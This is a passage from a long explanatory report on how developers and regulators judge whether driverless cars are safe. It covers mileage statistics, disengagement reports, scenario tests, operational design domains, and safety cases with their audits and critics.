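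But somebody has to turn that proof into a probability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 per cent. Here a success means a car with a hundredth of the human fatality rate, and there is no record of eight such cars.

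To show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the confident assessor needs about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. Much of this increase arises because the method is conservative. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a good car would kill only one person in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, which makes the death very strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

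Zhao, Salako and colleagues also calculated how far a new software version can rely on the old version's safety record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99 per cent confidence it needs 19 million, and with 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version drove. The last figure is so high because the assessor still sees a 20 per cent chance that the new version is worse, by an unknown amount. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city. Mobileye was therefore wrong that every change must reset the mileage count to zero, but a developer needs very strong evidence about an update to rely on most of the earlier miles.

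Such estimates can also go wrong when logs omit how a system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor failed four times without recording whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. They show that an assessor using such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even after trying to allow for the missing detail.

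### Disengagement reports

California produced the best-known public numbers on test driving. Companies that test with a safety driver must report each disengagement, an occasion when the driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Testers covered more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to its motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2026). Disengagements are far more frequent than serious crashes, so they seem to offer a way round the shortage of crash data. Journalists and researchers have used them to follow the industry's progress.

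Disengagement counts depend heavily on the driver. If one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait, the first will report more disengagements even if the cars are identical. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that some takeovers happen only because the ride is uncomfortable, while some real dangers go unrecorded because neither the car nor the driver noticed them. As the car improves, the driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because supervision has got worse. A company that wants a low count also has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening, which makes testing more dangerous.

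The trend is no more reliable than the count as a guide to safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the models useful for forecasting. They advise developers to use such forecasts to plan road tests but not to judge safety, because a long run of improvement does not guarantee that the latest update improved the car. If an update makes the car much worse, the forecast stays the same until the failures begin.

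### The cost of waiting

Holding autonomous cars back until they have driven billions of miles also leads to deaths, because people go on dying in ordinary cars in the meantime. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled this effect in 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators require cars to be nearly perfect, so they arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario.

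RAND explains that the model works out the consequences of the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve, so these totals are not forecasts. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right moment to deploy the cars probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had not influenced the research.

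The argument works well against a demand for near-perfection, but a regulator cannot use it to identify which cars are 10 per cent safer than people. Showing an improvement of that size in deaths would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's own formula, and Kalra conceded that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. If a regulator mistakenly admits a car that is worse than human drivers, early release causes extra deaths for as long as the mistake goes unnoticed.

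Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and recommended pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical version of this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a few cars, to limit driving while the risk is least certain, and adds more as safe miles accumulate. The company still needs other evidence to justify putting the first cars on the road.

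## Scenario tests and restricted operating conditions

Some of the evidence that a company's first cars are safe comes from scenario tests, which engineers can run without waiting for dangerous situations to occur in traffic. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) keeps the list of scenarios short.

### From a sentence to a test

PEGASUS, a German research project, developed a method for writing such situations down. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 under a contract from the federal economics ministry, with Audi and Opel among the participants, according to the German Aerospace Center's page *PEGASUS*. Its example was a "motorway chauffeur", a Level 3 system. Slides by PEGASUS (2018) specify a car that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams and changes lanes by itself. Germany's highway research institute, BASt, says the project aimed to close gaps in testing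 before the release of such systems.

The method describes each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes it in ordinary words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as speeds and distances, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so that testers can run and repeat it. In its outline of the approach, the German research association SafeTRANS (2018) explains that the abstract scenarios need a formal notation so that a computer can generate concrete test cases from them.

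In a motorway cut-in, the functional scenario is that a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated one. An engineer might give it four parameters: the automated car's speed, the other car's speed, the gap between them as the other car crosses the lane marking, and how fast it moves sideways. The gap might range from 5 to 80 metres. In one concrete scenario, the automated car travels at 108 km/h, the other at 72 km/h, the gap is 15 metres and the sideways speed is 1 metre per second. With 20 values for each parameter, the logical scenario contains 160,000 concrete ones. Adding two more parameters, for road grip and for braking by the other car, would raise the number to 64 million.

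The testers also have to decide which of these the car must survive. For cut-ins, they can use UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping. According to the text on the legal site Lexploria, its cut-in requirement applies if the other car holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation then allows the automated car a delay *ρ* of 0.35 seconds and assumes that it can brake at *b* = 6 metres per second squared. If the cars are closing at speed *v*, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the gap *g* satisfies

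*g* > *ρv* + *v*²/(2*b*)

In the example, *v* is 10 metres per second and the limit is 3.5 + 8.3 = 11.8 metres. The car must therefore pass the test at 15 metres. If the closing speed doubles, the limit rises to about 40 metres.

The choice of parameters affects the result as much as the formula does. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, point out that the regulation assumes particular parameters for its three types of scenario without further consideration. In the cut-in above, for instance, the other car never brakes, so no combination of the four parameters produces the harder situation in which a driver cuts in and then brakes for a queue.

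### A careful driver as the yardstick

ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, offers two kinds of pass criterion, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. A company can set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour per hour, or it can require the car to prevent every crash that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. To check the rate, the company must know how often each situation occurs on real roads, but it can apply a model of a careful driver to one scenario at a time.

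Regulation 157 uses the careful driver for conditions that its formulas do not cover. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) links this choice to the difficulty of proving that a system has reached a target accident rate in each ODD. The driver is a small program that detects a danger, waits for a reaction time and brakes. If the program avoids a crash, the automated car has to avoid it too. If the model driver needed a full second before braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of 18.3 metres in the cut-in example, so it could not have prevented a crash at 10 metres.

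The regulation's original models had only two possible responses, no reaction or full braking. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can also serve as a model driver, and European researchers who compared it with those models found it more sophisticated but still all-or-nothing. A defensive driver eases off when a car in the next lane starts to drift, well before an emergency. The researchers' own Fuzzy Safety Model, developed to support the regulation, is meant to represent that kind of anticipation. It also sets a stricter test, because a driver who anticipates avoids more crashes, but like the other models it does not include swerving.

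One comparison casts doubt on whether the regulation's two driver models drive like careful people. Researchers tested the models on 38 near-crash cut-ins recorded in everyday American driving. Both models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later. This suggests that the models set a lenient standard, although near-crash recordings include only drivers who avoided a collision.

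### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with its own driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model represents a sober driver who never looks away from the road, and Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, acknowledge that no such person exists. They based its response time on recordings of people who were watching the road when a conflict began. The more abruptly a situation becomes surprising, the faster the model responds. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, an advantage a real driver lacks. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

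Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only situations of that kind, in which another road user does something surprising. Before starting driverless taxi rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the company simulated more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. Engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the software had to have no more collisions and no more events with a serious risk of injury than NIEON. For a pedestrian, "serious" meant at least a 10 per cent chance of a severe injury, or 1.5 per cent if the pedestrian was a child. Waymo also gave NIEON faster reactions in the groups with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those groups harder to pass.

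The software met the criterion, though Kusano and colleagues do not say by what margin. Comparing results group by group makes sense because good results with cars then cannot offset poor ones with cyclists. But the scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, so the result is not a crash rate. The tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods, and secondary crashes, such as when the taxi brakes hard for a pedestrian and the car behind swerves into someone else.

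People still had to interpret the collision counts. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous release. Kusano and colleagues traced this to the new software braking earlier and harder, whereas the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour to be more cautious and, since the group still met the criterion, made no changes. Their reading is reasonable, but it means a collision count alone could not rank the two releases. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that simulated tests centre on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to judge how well a car drives.

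### Formal methods as a source of tests

A company can run thousands of scenarios in simulation but only a few dozen with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used formal methods to pick those few, with some of the money coming from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian walks into the road, hesitates and walks on. They described it in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and varied three parameters:

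- The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car.
- The pedestrian walks 4 to 7 metres before hesitating.
- The hesitation lasts 1 to 3 seconds.

The safety requirement was a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. It required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to be more than 2.5 metres apart at every moment. A program ran 1,294 combinations of conditions in a simulated copy of a Californian test track and recorded by what margin each run met or broke the requirement. About 2 per cent of the runs broke it.

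From these, Fremont and colleagues chose two combinations that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They ran them 23 times on the real track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Five of the eight runs of the failed combinations were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe. The numbers are small, but the selection was clearly useful, because random picks from the same ranges would have failed in simulation only one time in fifty. Setting up the equipment before the first run also took eight people half a day, which is a good reason to avoid wasted runs. Replaying the data showed that planning errors had caused four of the six unsafe runs. In the run with the collision, the software had failed to detect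 the dummy for at least a second.

A model checker can also generate the scenarios. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, uses one to try to prove that a certain sequence of manoeuvres on a motorway can never happen. Because the claim is false, the model checker returns a counterexample that shows how to produce the sequence. Their program fills in the details, runs the scenario in a simulator with the real driving software, and checks both whether the car stayed safe and whether the intended situation arose. The model of the car can be crude, because an error in it leads to an irrelevant test instead of a false guarantee. This makes the method much easier to apply to learned software than a proof.

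O'Kelly and colleagues moved further from proof by simulating rare events. They think that verifying a car's "correctness" is infeasible because the word is defined by its exceptions. If an automated car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it, and nobody is hurt, whether it drove correctly depends on who is judging. They therefore estimated how often a car comes dangerously close to a collision. In their simulation of a Californian motorway, the program learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 per cent. For one very rare event, 1.3 million ordinary simulated drives gave a probability of about 12 in a million. With only 100,000 drives, the standard error was about 14 in a million for ordinary sampling and 9 in a million for their method, which is a real improvement but still leaves a rough estimate. They note that an engineer could also measure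 danger with a formal rule, such as RSS or a formula in temporal logic, and still estimate the probability statistically.

Drawing on experience at BMW, Nenchev (2024) writes in *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* that engineers often limit formal proof to simple controllers for following a vehicle, keeping a lane or changing lanes, and a simple model of other traffic. Controllers that a computer derives from formal requirements mostly serve as safety limiters or monitors for ordinary controllers, partly because nobody has a good formal description of a comfortable ride.

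### Writing and widening an operational design domain

A developer writes an operational design domain (ODD) as a list of conditions with permitted values, such as a maximum speed limit, types of junction, weather and hours of operation. If the car never turns left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, for example, the developer can drop every scenario that involves such a turn.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs east of Phoenix, Arizona. The comparison by Kusano and colleagues shows that Waymo replaced some operating conditions with others when it prepared to enter San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

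| Condition | Phoenix suburbs | San Francisco and downtown Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Urban and suburban | Dense urban |
| Highest speed limit | 45 mph | 30 mph |
| Tunnels | Yes | No |
| Roundabouts | Yes | No |
| Light rail crossings | None in the area | Yes |

Lower speeds partly made up for denser streets. Cars with test drivers had already collected data in the new areas, where they recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs. In San Francisco, the cars were 50 times as likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Waymo kept the suburban scenarios that still applied and added new ones, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Because the permitted conditions included light fog, the engineers repeated the whole evaluation with simulated fog. Waymo may start a service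 in a small area under limited conditions and expand both within months, as evidence accumulates.

The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its operating domain. It can check its location against a map, but weather is harder to judge because fog impairs the same sensors the car uses to detect it. The car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it is about to leave the domain or has a fault. Slowing down and pulling over works well on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a tunnel or on a light rail crossing is itself a hazard. This is one reason to test the fallback separately for each kind of road.

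Remote assistance handles some of the remaining situations. When the software requests help, staff at a distant centre view the car's camera feeds and confirm, for example, whether a road is closed, or suggest a way round an obstacle. Waymo's staff do not steer the car, so the software still controls every movement and must keep the car safe while it waits for a response or if the connection fails. Remote assistance lets a company operate in streets that its software cannot always interpret, but the safety evidence for the service must then cover the staff, their workload and the network as well as the car.

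### Situations missing from the list

A catalogue of test scenarios can include only situations that someone has thought of or seen. ISO 26262 deals with faults in components, while a second car-industry standard, ISO 21448, deals with danger when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works perfectly but the car's software does not recognise a person lying in the road. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a scheme from ISO 21448 that classes every situation as known or unknown to the developers and as safe or unsafe for the car. The goal is to reduce the number of unsafe situations, both known and unknown. Engineers can fix the known ones, but they first have to find the unknown ones, and nobody can measure how many are left.

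Waymo produced a rare figure for the gaps in a scenario database. Before its launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided with someone who had acted unexpectedly. The database did not cover 106 of these events (25 per cent), including 46 in which a vehicle had pulled out of a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not foreseen.

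Kusano and colleagues take this as evidence that the database already covered most events and that road testing fills the gaps. Both are true, but a quarter is a large share to be missing for a company with more than ten years of road testing. If the next 419 events were all in the database, the rule of three would put the missing share below about 0.7 per cent, but only for events like those the test drivers encountered. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would probably not be among them, and it might be fatal.

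Nenchev lists the questions that remain after a carmaker has used every kind of test: whether engineers understand the surroundings well enough to identify all relevant situations, whether the requirements are complete and correctly divided among the components, and whether the tests cover those requirements. He adds that companies often respond by pointing to their processes and simplified models and arguing that the remaining gaps do not compromise safety.

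Traffic also changes after a scenario catalogue is finished. Rented electric scooters spread through American cities from about 2018, so a catalogue written two years earlier is unlikely to have included them. Waymo's suburban scenarios included riders who travelled along the road like vehicles and riders who used crossings like pedestrians, but few who started on a crossing and suddenly swerved off it. In the new areas, Waymo's cars met fast scooters and skateboards at close range 17 times as often as in the suburbs. An ODD that specifies streets with a 30 mph limit doesn't reflect changes in the traffic on those streets.

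### Simulated people and real ones

An experiment with a simulated driver supports Mobileye's warning that a simulator can misrepresent how people react to a new planner. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published driver model of the kind that automated cars might use to predict what nearby drivers will do. The researchers trained the model on 3,279 lane changes by real drivers and then put it in those same situations. It crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases, and its safety margins in the rest were unrealistic. Other models may do better.

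Waymo guards against simulator errors by building most of its scenarios from real sensor recordings and by repeating about 70 of them on a track before each new driverless launch. The simulation has to show at least as many collisions as the track does. Because Waymo repeats this check with the software it is about to release, the check answers part of Mobileye's objection. But it works only with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not cover high-speed crashes with other cars or the ways people might react to a car that behaves oddly.

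Fremont and colleagues measured how far track results differed from simulation. One combination passed in simulation with 5.85 metres between the centres of the car and the dummy. On the track, that distance was 6.36 metres in one run and 1.94 metres in another. When they simulated four of the track runs again from the recorded data, the worst mismatch in each averaged between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds. They concluded that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to support guarantees about the real car.

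### What a passed test establishes

The strongest criticism of scenario testing comes from Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for helping to found model checking. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that the results can make a system look safer or less safe than it is. Some tools let simulated drivers behave so recklessly that no car could cope. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents that one such tool generated.

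A car can also pass a test by luck. Suppose it and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merging point at the same time. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, the car passes even if it ignores all other traffic. Li and colleagues would count a test only if the car would fail it without changing speed.

Their deeper objection is to generalizing from tested cases to untested ones. Engineers usually assume that a car that handles a hard version of a situation will also handle easier versions. Li and colleagues checked this in simulation on eight openly available driving programs, which mostly had to decide whether to go ahead of an approaching car. Five sometimes handled a hard version safely but failed an easier one. These included all four programs that use a neural network for the whole task, from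 sensors to steering. One of these four merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, although the second car should have made no difference.

Seven of the eight also braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it passed through that speed while braking from 30. Some of the difference may be harmless, since a car that is already braking has no reaction delay, and 26 metres is slightly less than it travels in a second at that speed. Even so, a safe stop from the higher speed does not establish a safe stop from the lower one.

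Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot give strong enough guarantees for present systems, and that designers should build cars to behave consistently so that a few hard tests can stand in for many easy ones. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could ensure such consistency in a program that is a single neural network.

Defenders of scenario testing can reply that these were open programs in a simulator, so the failure rates do not apply to a commercial taxi. Waymo also runs every candidate release on the full set of scenarios, not just the hardest ones. But it lets one scenario stand for similar ones. For instance, when a car pulls out of a driveway, Waymo's engineers treat a road with two lanes in the same direction as equivalent to one with five. They say testing every possible appearance of every object would take hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios.

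O'Kelly and colleagues' method does not need to assume consistency, because it counts erratic failures wherever they occur, at the rate its traffic model implies. But it produces a probability of failure, and someone still has to decide whether that probability is acceptable.

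## Safety cases: structured argument and outside audit

Driverless-car companies usually justify that decision in a safety case. The author starts with a broad claim, such as that a taxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, the author argues that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The author also states the assumptions and the conditions of use, since a case for Phoenix does not cover Stockholm in winter.

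### Reactors, oil platforms and railways

Britain wrote safety cases into its regulations largely in response to accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament required licences for commercial nuclear sites, and operators came to justify each plant to inspectors in a written case. In 1988, explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and the government made this compulsory in 1992. Similar rules for railway companies followed in 1994. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces the term to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (Leveson, 2011, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*).

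Under the offshore rules, the operator chose how to control the hazards but could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case, so the case was a deployment gate. Carmakers also had to write a safety case under ISO 26262, but no government inspector had to accept it. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) compares the ISO 26262 requirement with the long-standing rule for railways.

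### A pedestrian at a crossing

Suppose a company claims that its taxi yields to pedestrians at marked crossings when it is travelling at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| If the car locates a pedestrian at least 20 metres ahead, the planner stops it before the crossing | Formal proof | The car responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder |
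| The car locates pedestrians at crossings from at least 20 metres | Recordings of 30,000 pedestrians, none located late | Few recordings show heavy rain or wheelchair users |
| The car copes with pedestrians who hesitate, turn back or appear from behind a van | Scenario tests in simulation and on a track | The simulator matches the track, and the list covers local behaviour |
| These assumptions stay true in service | Fleet data on braking, maintenance and failures to yield | Before release, the data come only from cars with a safety driver |

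The proof is the earlier stopping-distance calculation. The car travels 5 metres before it responds and 12.5 metres while braking, which leaves 2.5 metres to spare. By the rule of three, the recordings put the rate of late detections below about one in 10,000, as long as the recorded streets resemble those where the taxi will drive. The scenario tests cover the cases outside the theorem, where people appear closer than 20 metres. Nenchev adds that a company must validate its simulator before simulated results can count for much in the case or replace road tests.

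The company could replace the proof with tests of the planner on a million simulated approaches, and the rest of the case would stay the same. But the proof covers every speed and distance in the model, so an assessor can spend more time on the detection claim, where the evidence is weaker.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains in *Assurance Cases* that formal verification shows only that one formal model is consistent with another. The rest of a safety case must show that the model matches the real program, the specification is the right one, the verified version is the one in use, the proof tools are sound, and the assumptions hold. NASA researchers wrote the upper part of a safety case for the Swift, an uncrewed aircraft, by hand and used a program to generate the lower part from formal proofs.

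The list of scenarios is hard to complete. Rushby had heard of a collection in which 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287.

Rushby also gives a reason to build the safety case before collecting miles. Littlewood and Strigini had found that completing *m* demands without a failure, such as *m* hours of operation, barely justifies expecting another *m* without one. With the same record, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the system has no faults can be reasonably confident of another 10*m*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues used the same reasoning to reduce the number of test miles. The weakness in both cases is that somebody has to justify the initial confidence. Rushby credits the result to the reliability researchers Povyakalo, Strigini and Bishop, and considers it the best explanation of how assurance works for conventional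 systems such as aircraft. He expects less prior confidence in cars that rely on machine learning, and calls his own proposals for increasing it highly speculative.

### Why existing standards did not fit

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner of Carnegie Mellon University examined how ISO 26262 applies to a car without a driver. In such a car, engineers can no longer lower a hazard's rating on the grounds that a driver could control it, and the software has to handle its own failures as well as other people's mistakes.

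The standard also assumes that engineers write requirements, build software to meet them and trace each test back to a requirement. A learned pedestrian detector has a large set of labelled images in place of requirements. Nobody can look through the images to check whether the set is complete, and the network may have learned an accidental feature of them. Planning software that makes random choices can also behave differently when engineers repeat the same test.

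Koopman and Wagner suggested that companies start in limited conditions rather than wait for a proof of the whole car. They also suggested injecting faults to see how the car responds, and pairing complex software with a runtime monitor built to the existing standards.

Waymo's engineers also found the standard a poor fit. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, write that analysing components separately may be less useful for a Level 4 system than studying how they interact. They also had doubts about formal rules for safe distances, because agreeing on the numbers gets harder as cars enter more complex traffic and some of the rules are more about avoiding blame than responding sensibly to other people's mistakes.

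Companies therefore had to assemble their own arguments, and many were poor. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) collected lessons from good and bad attempts. It treats formal verification as one common type of argument, alongside simulation, field testing, a record of previous use and compliance with standards written for ordinary cars. Kane and colleagues point out that software that passes a test suite is free only of the bugs the suite can find. Field testing has a related weakness, because the usual statistics treat failures as random and independent, while software tends to fail every time a particular unusual situation arises.

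### What UL 4600 demands and leaves open

UL 4600, published in April 2020, was the first standard to build the evaluation of a driverless car around a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards and testing organisation, developed it with Koopman and Wagner's company, Edge Case Research. The standard contains long lists of topics that a safety case must either address or justify omitting, including learned software, maintenance, recharging and towing, as well as driving. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the case's claims remain true after release.

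UL 4600 leaves the engineering method to the company. It does not specify a number of test miles, a notation for the argument or a pass mark for safety, so a company can conform without a formal proof. This lets a company use new methods before a committee has approved them. It also lets two companies conform while accepting different levels of risk, much as two cities could adopt Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with different braking values.

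### Uber's framework and Aurora's trucks

Uber published a safety case framework in 2019, a year after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The top claim was that its vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims supported it: the vehicles had to be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Engineers drew the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows for goals, strategies and evidence. Uber released the tree but not the evidence needed to support it.

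Aurora, a company that develops driverless trucks, agreed to buy Uber's self-driving unit in December 2020 and published its own framework, with the same five headings, in 2021. It used its safety case as an internal gate and regularly told investors what share of the claims for its first route it had completed. That share didn't measure the remaining risk, because one open claim about stopping on a motorway could matter more than a hundred completed claims about paperwork.

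Aurora completed its safety case and began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's maker, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the safety case showed that this was unnecessary, but Paccar had its own reputation at stake and was not satisfied.

### Who decides at Waymo

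Waymo had only 74,000 driverless miles when it described its approval process in October 2020, far too few to draw any conclusions about deaths. Webb and colleagues rejected an ordinary driving test as too low a bar because it covers neither emergencies nor equipment failures. They combined several kinds of test with expert judgement. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolved the most important questions.

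*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company turns this process into a safety case. For each method of evaluation, the paper requires supporting claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. It then maps what each method covers. For example, the collision avoidance tests against the NIEON driver model don't cover conflicts that the car itself starts or cars with faulty equipment, so other methods have to cover them. This map makes it harder to treat a good test result as evidence about situations that were not tested.

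*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who approves a release, and lists twelve criteria. Some concern the car's predicted performance, such as its collision rate against a human benchmark, its compliance with traffic rules, its behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it gets stuck. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis, verified the requirements and dealt with known problems. Formal proof is not one of the twelve, although it could help to verify a requirement.

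Three groups take part in the decision:

- The owner of each method proposes targets and reports the results for the new release.
- A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports together and recommends a decision.
- The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and later approves or refuses the release.

The board also sets conditions on the release. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, send the software to a few cars first or allow more driving in one city than in another. These limits reduce the harm an undiscovered fault could do, which makes uncertainty easier to accept.

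Deployment requires the board's approval, but no single criterion must be met. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company combines the results qualitatively because nobody can yet add all the risks into one number. One bad indicator seldom blocks a release, though single events have done so in the past. This flexibility is sensible when a measurement is known to be unreliable, but it also lets a board under commercial pressure approve a release that has missed a target.

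### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can read the twelve criteria and several papers on the methods behind them. But the 2023 account describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a car is ready.

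The full safety case remains confidential. Waymo has said that companies typically share such documents with regulators rather than the public because they contain sensitive business information. Its *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) promises regulators "an unprecedented line of sight" into each company's reasoning. How much a regulator sees depends on what it may demand. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a draft American bill would require a safety case but not its approval before release.

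Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. They compared the programme with ISO 15026-2, a standard for the structure and contents of such cases, and with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. A second audit covered remote assistance and included a visit of several days to watch staff at work. TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed how Waymo works with police and fire crews. When Waymo (2024) announced that review, its head of safety best practices said the company had spent years "informing industry best practices", so it had helped to shape the kind of guidance that the auditors applied.

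These audits are useful evidence that Waymo has a real process and that its staff follow it. They do not establish that the cars meet the targets or that the targets are strict enough. Auditors of the pedestrian fragment could confirm that engineers had reviewed all 30,000 recordings as policy required, without assessing whether 30,000 was enough.

### Confirmation bias and the regulator's workload

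Leveson began studying safety cases when she advised the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people wanted the United States to adopt Britain's offshore system, and she wrote her 2011 paper to oppose it. She summarised her reasons on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread about the newspaper article *The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014).

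Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it, and reviewers of the finished argument are prone to the same bias. She argues that a company that has to follow a prescribed process cannot choose what to tell the regulator. That is an advantage where engineers know from long experience which process works. In 2016 nobody had that experience with driverless cars, and the nearest prescribed process was the one Koopman and Wagner had found inadequate.

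She also doubted that regulators could judge every kind of argument a company might invent. A European regulator told her that he accepted probability calculations because the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how he could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. An official assessing a neural network's detection rate is in a similar position.

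Staffing makes outside audit harder. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Leveson expected an American system of safety cases to result in inadequate oversight.

The company also chooses the claims, the targets and most of the evidence in its safety case, and it often hires the auditor. Leveson reported that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape rigorous procedures and write whatever they liked. In 2021, Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. That doesn't show that Waymo shared that motive, but its proposal would leave manufacturers in control of their own arguments.

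Leveson also pointed out that advocates had produced little scientific evidence that safety cases work better than prescriptive rules. Civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Andrew Rae of the University of York agreed in the same thread that nobody should make sweeping claims, but thought that differences between countries and industries made it extremely hard to isolate the effect of either approach.

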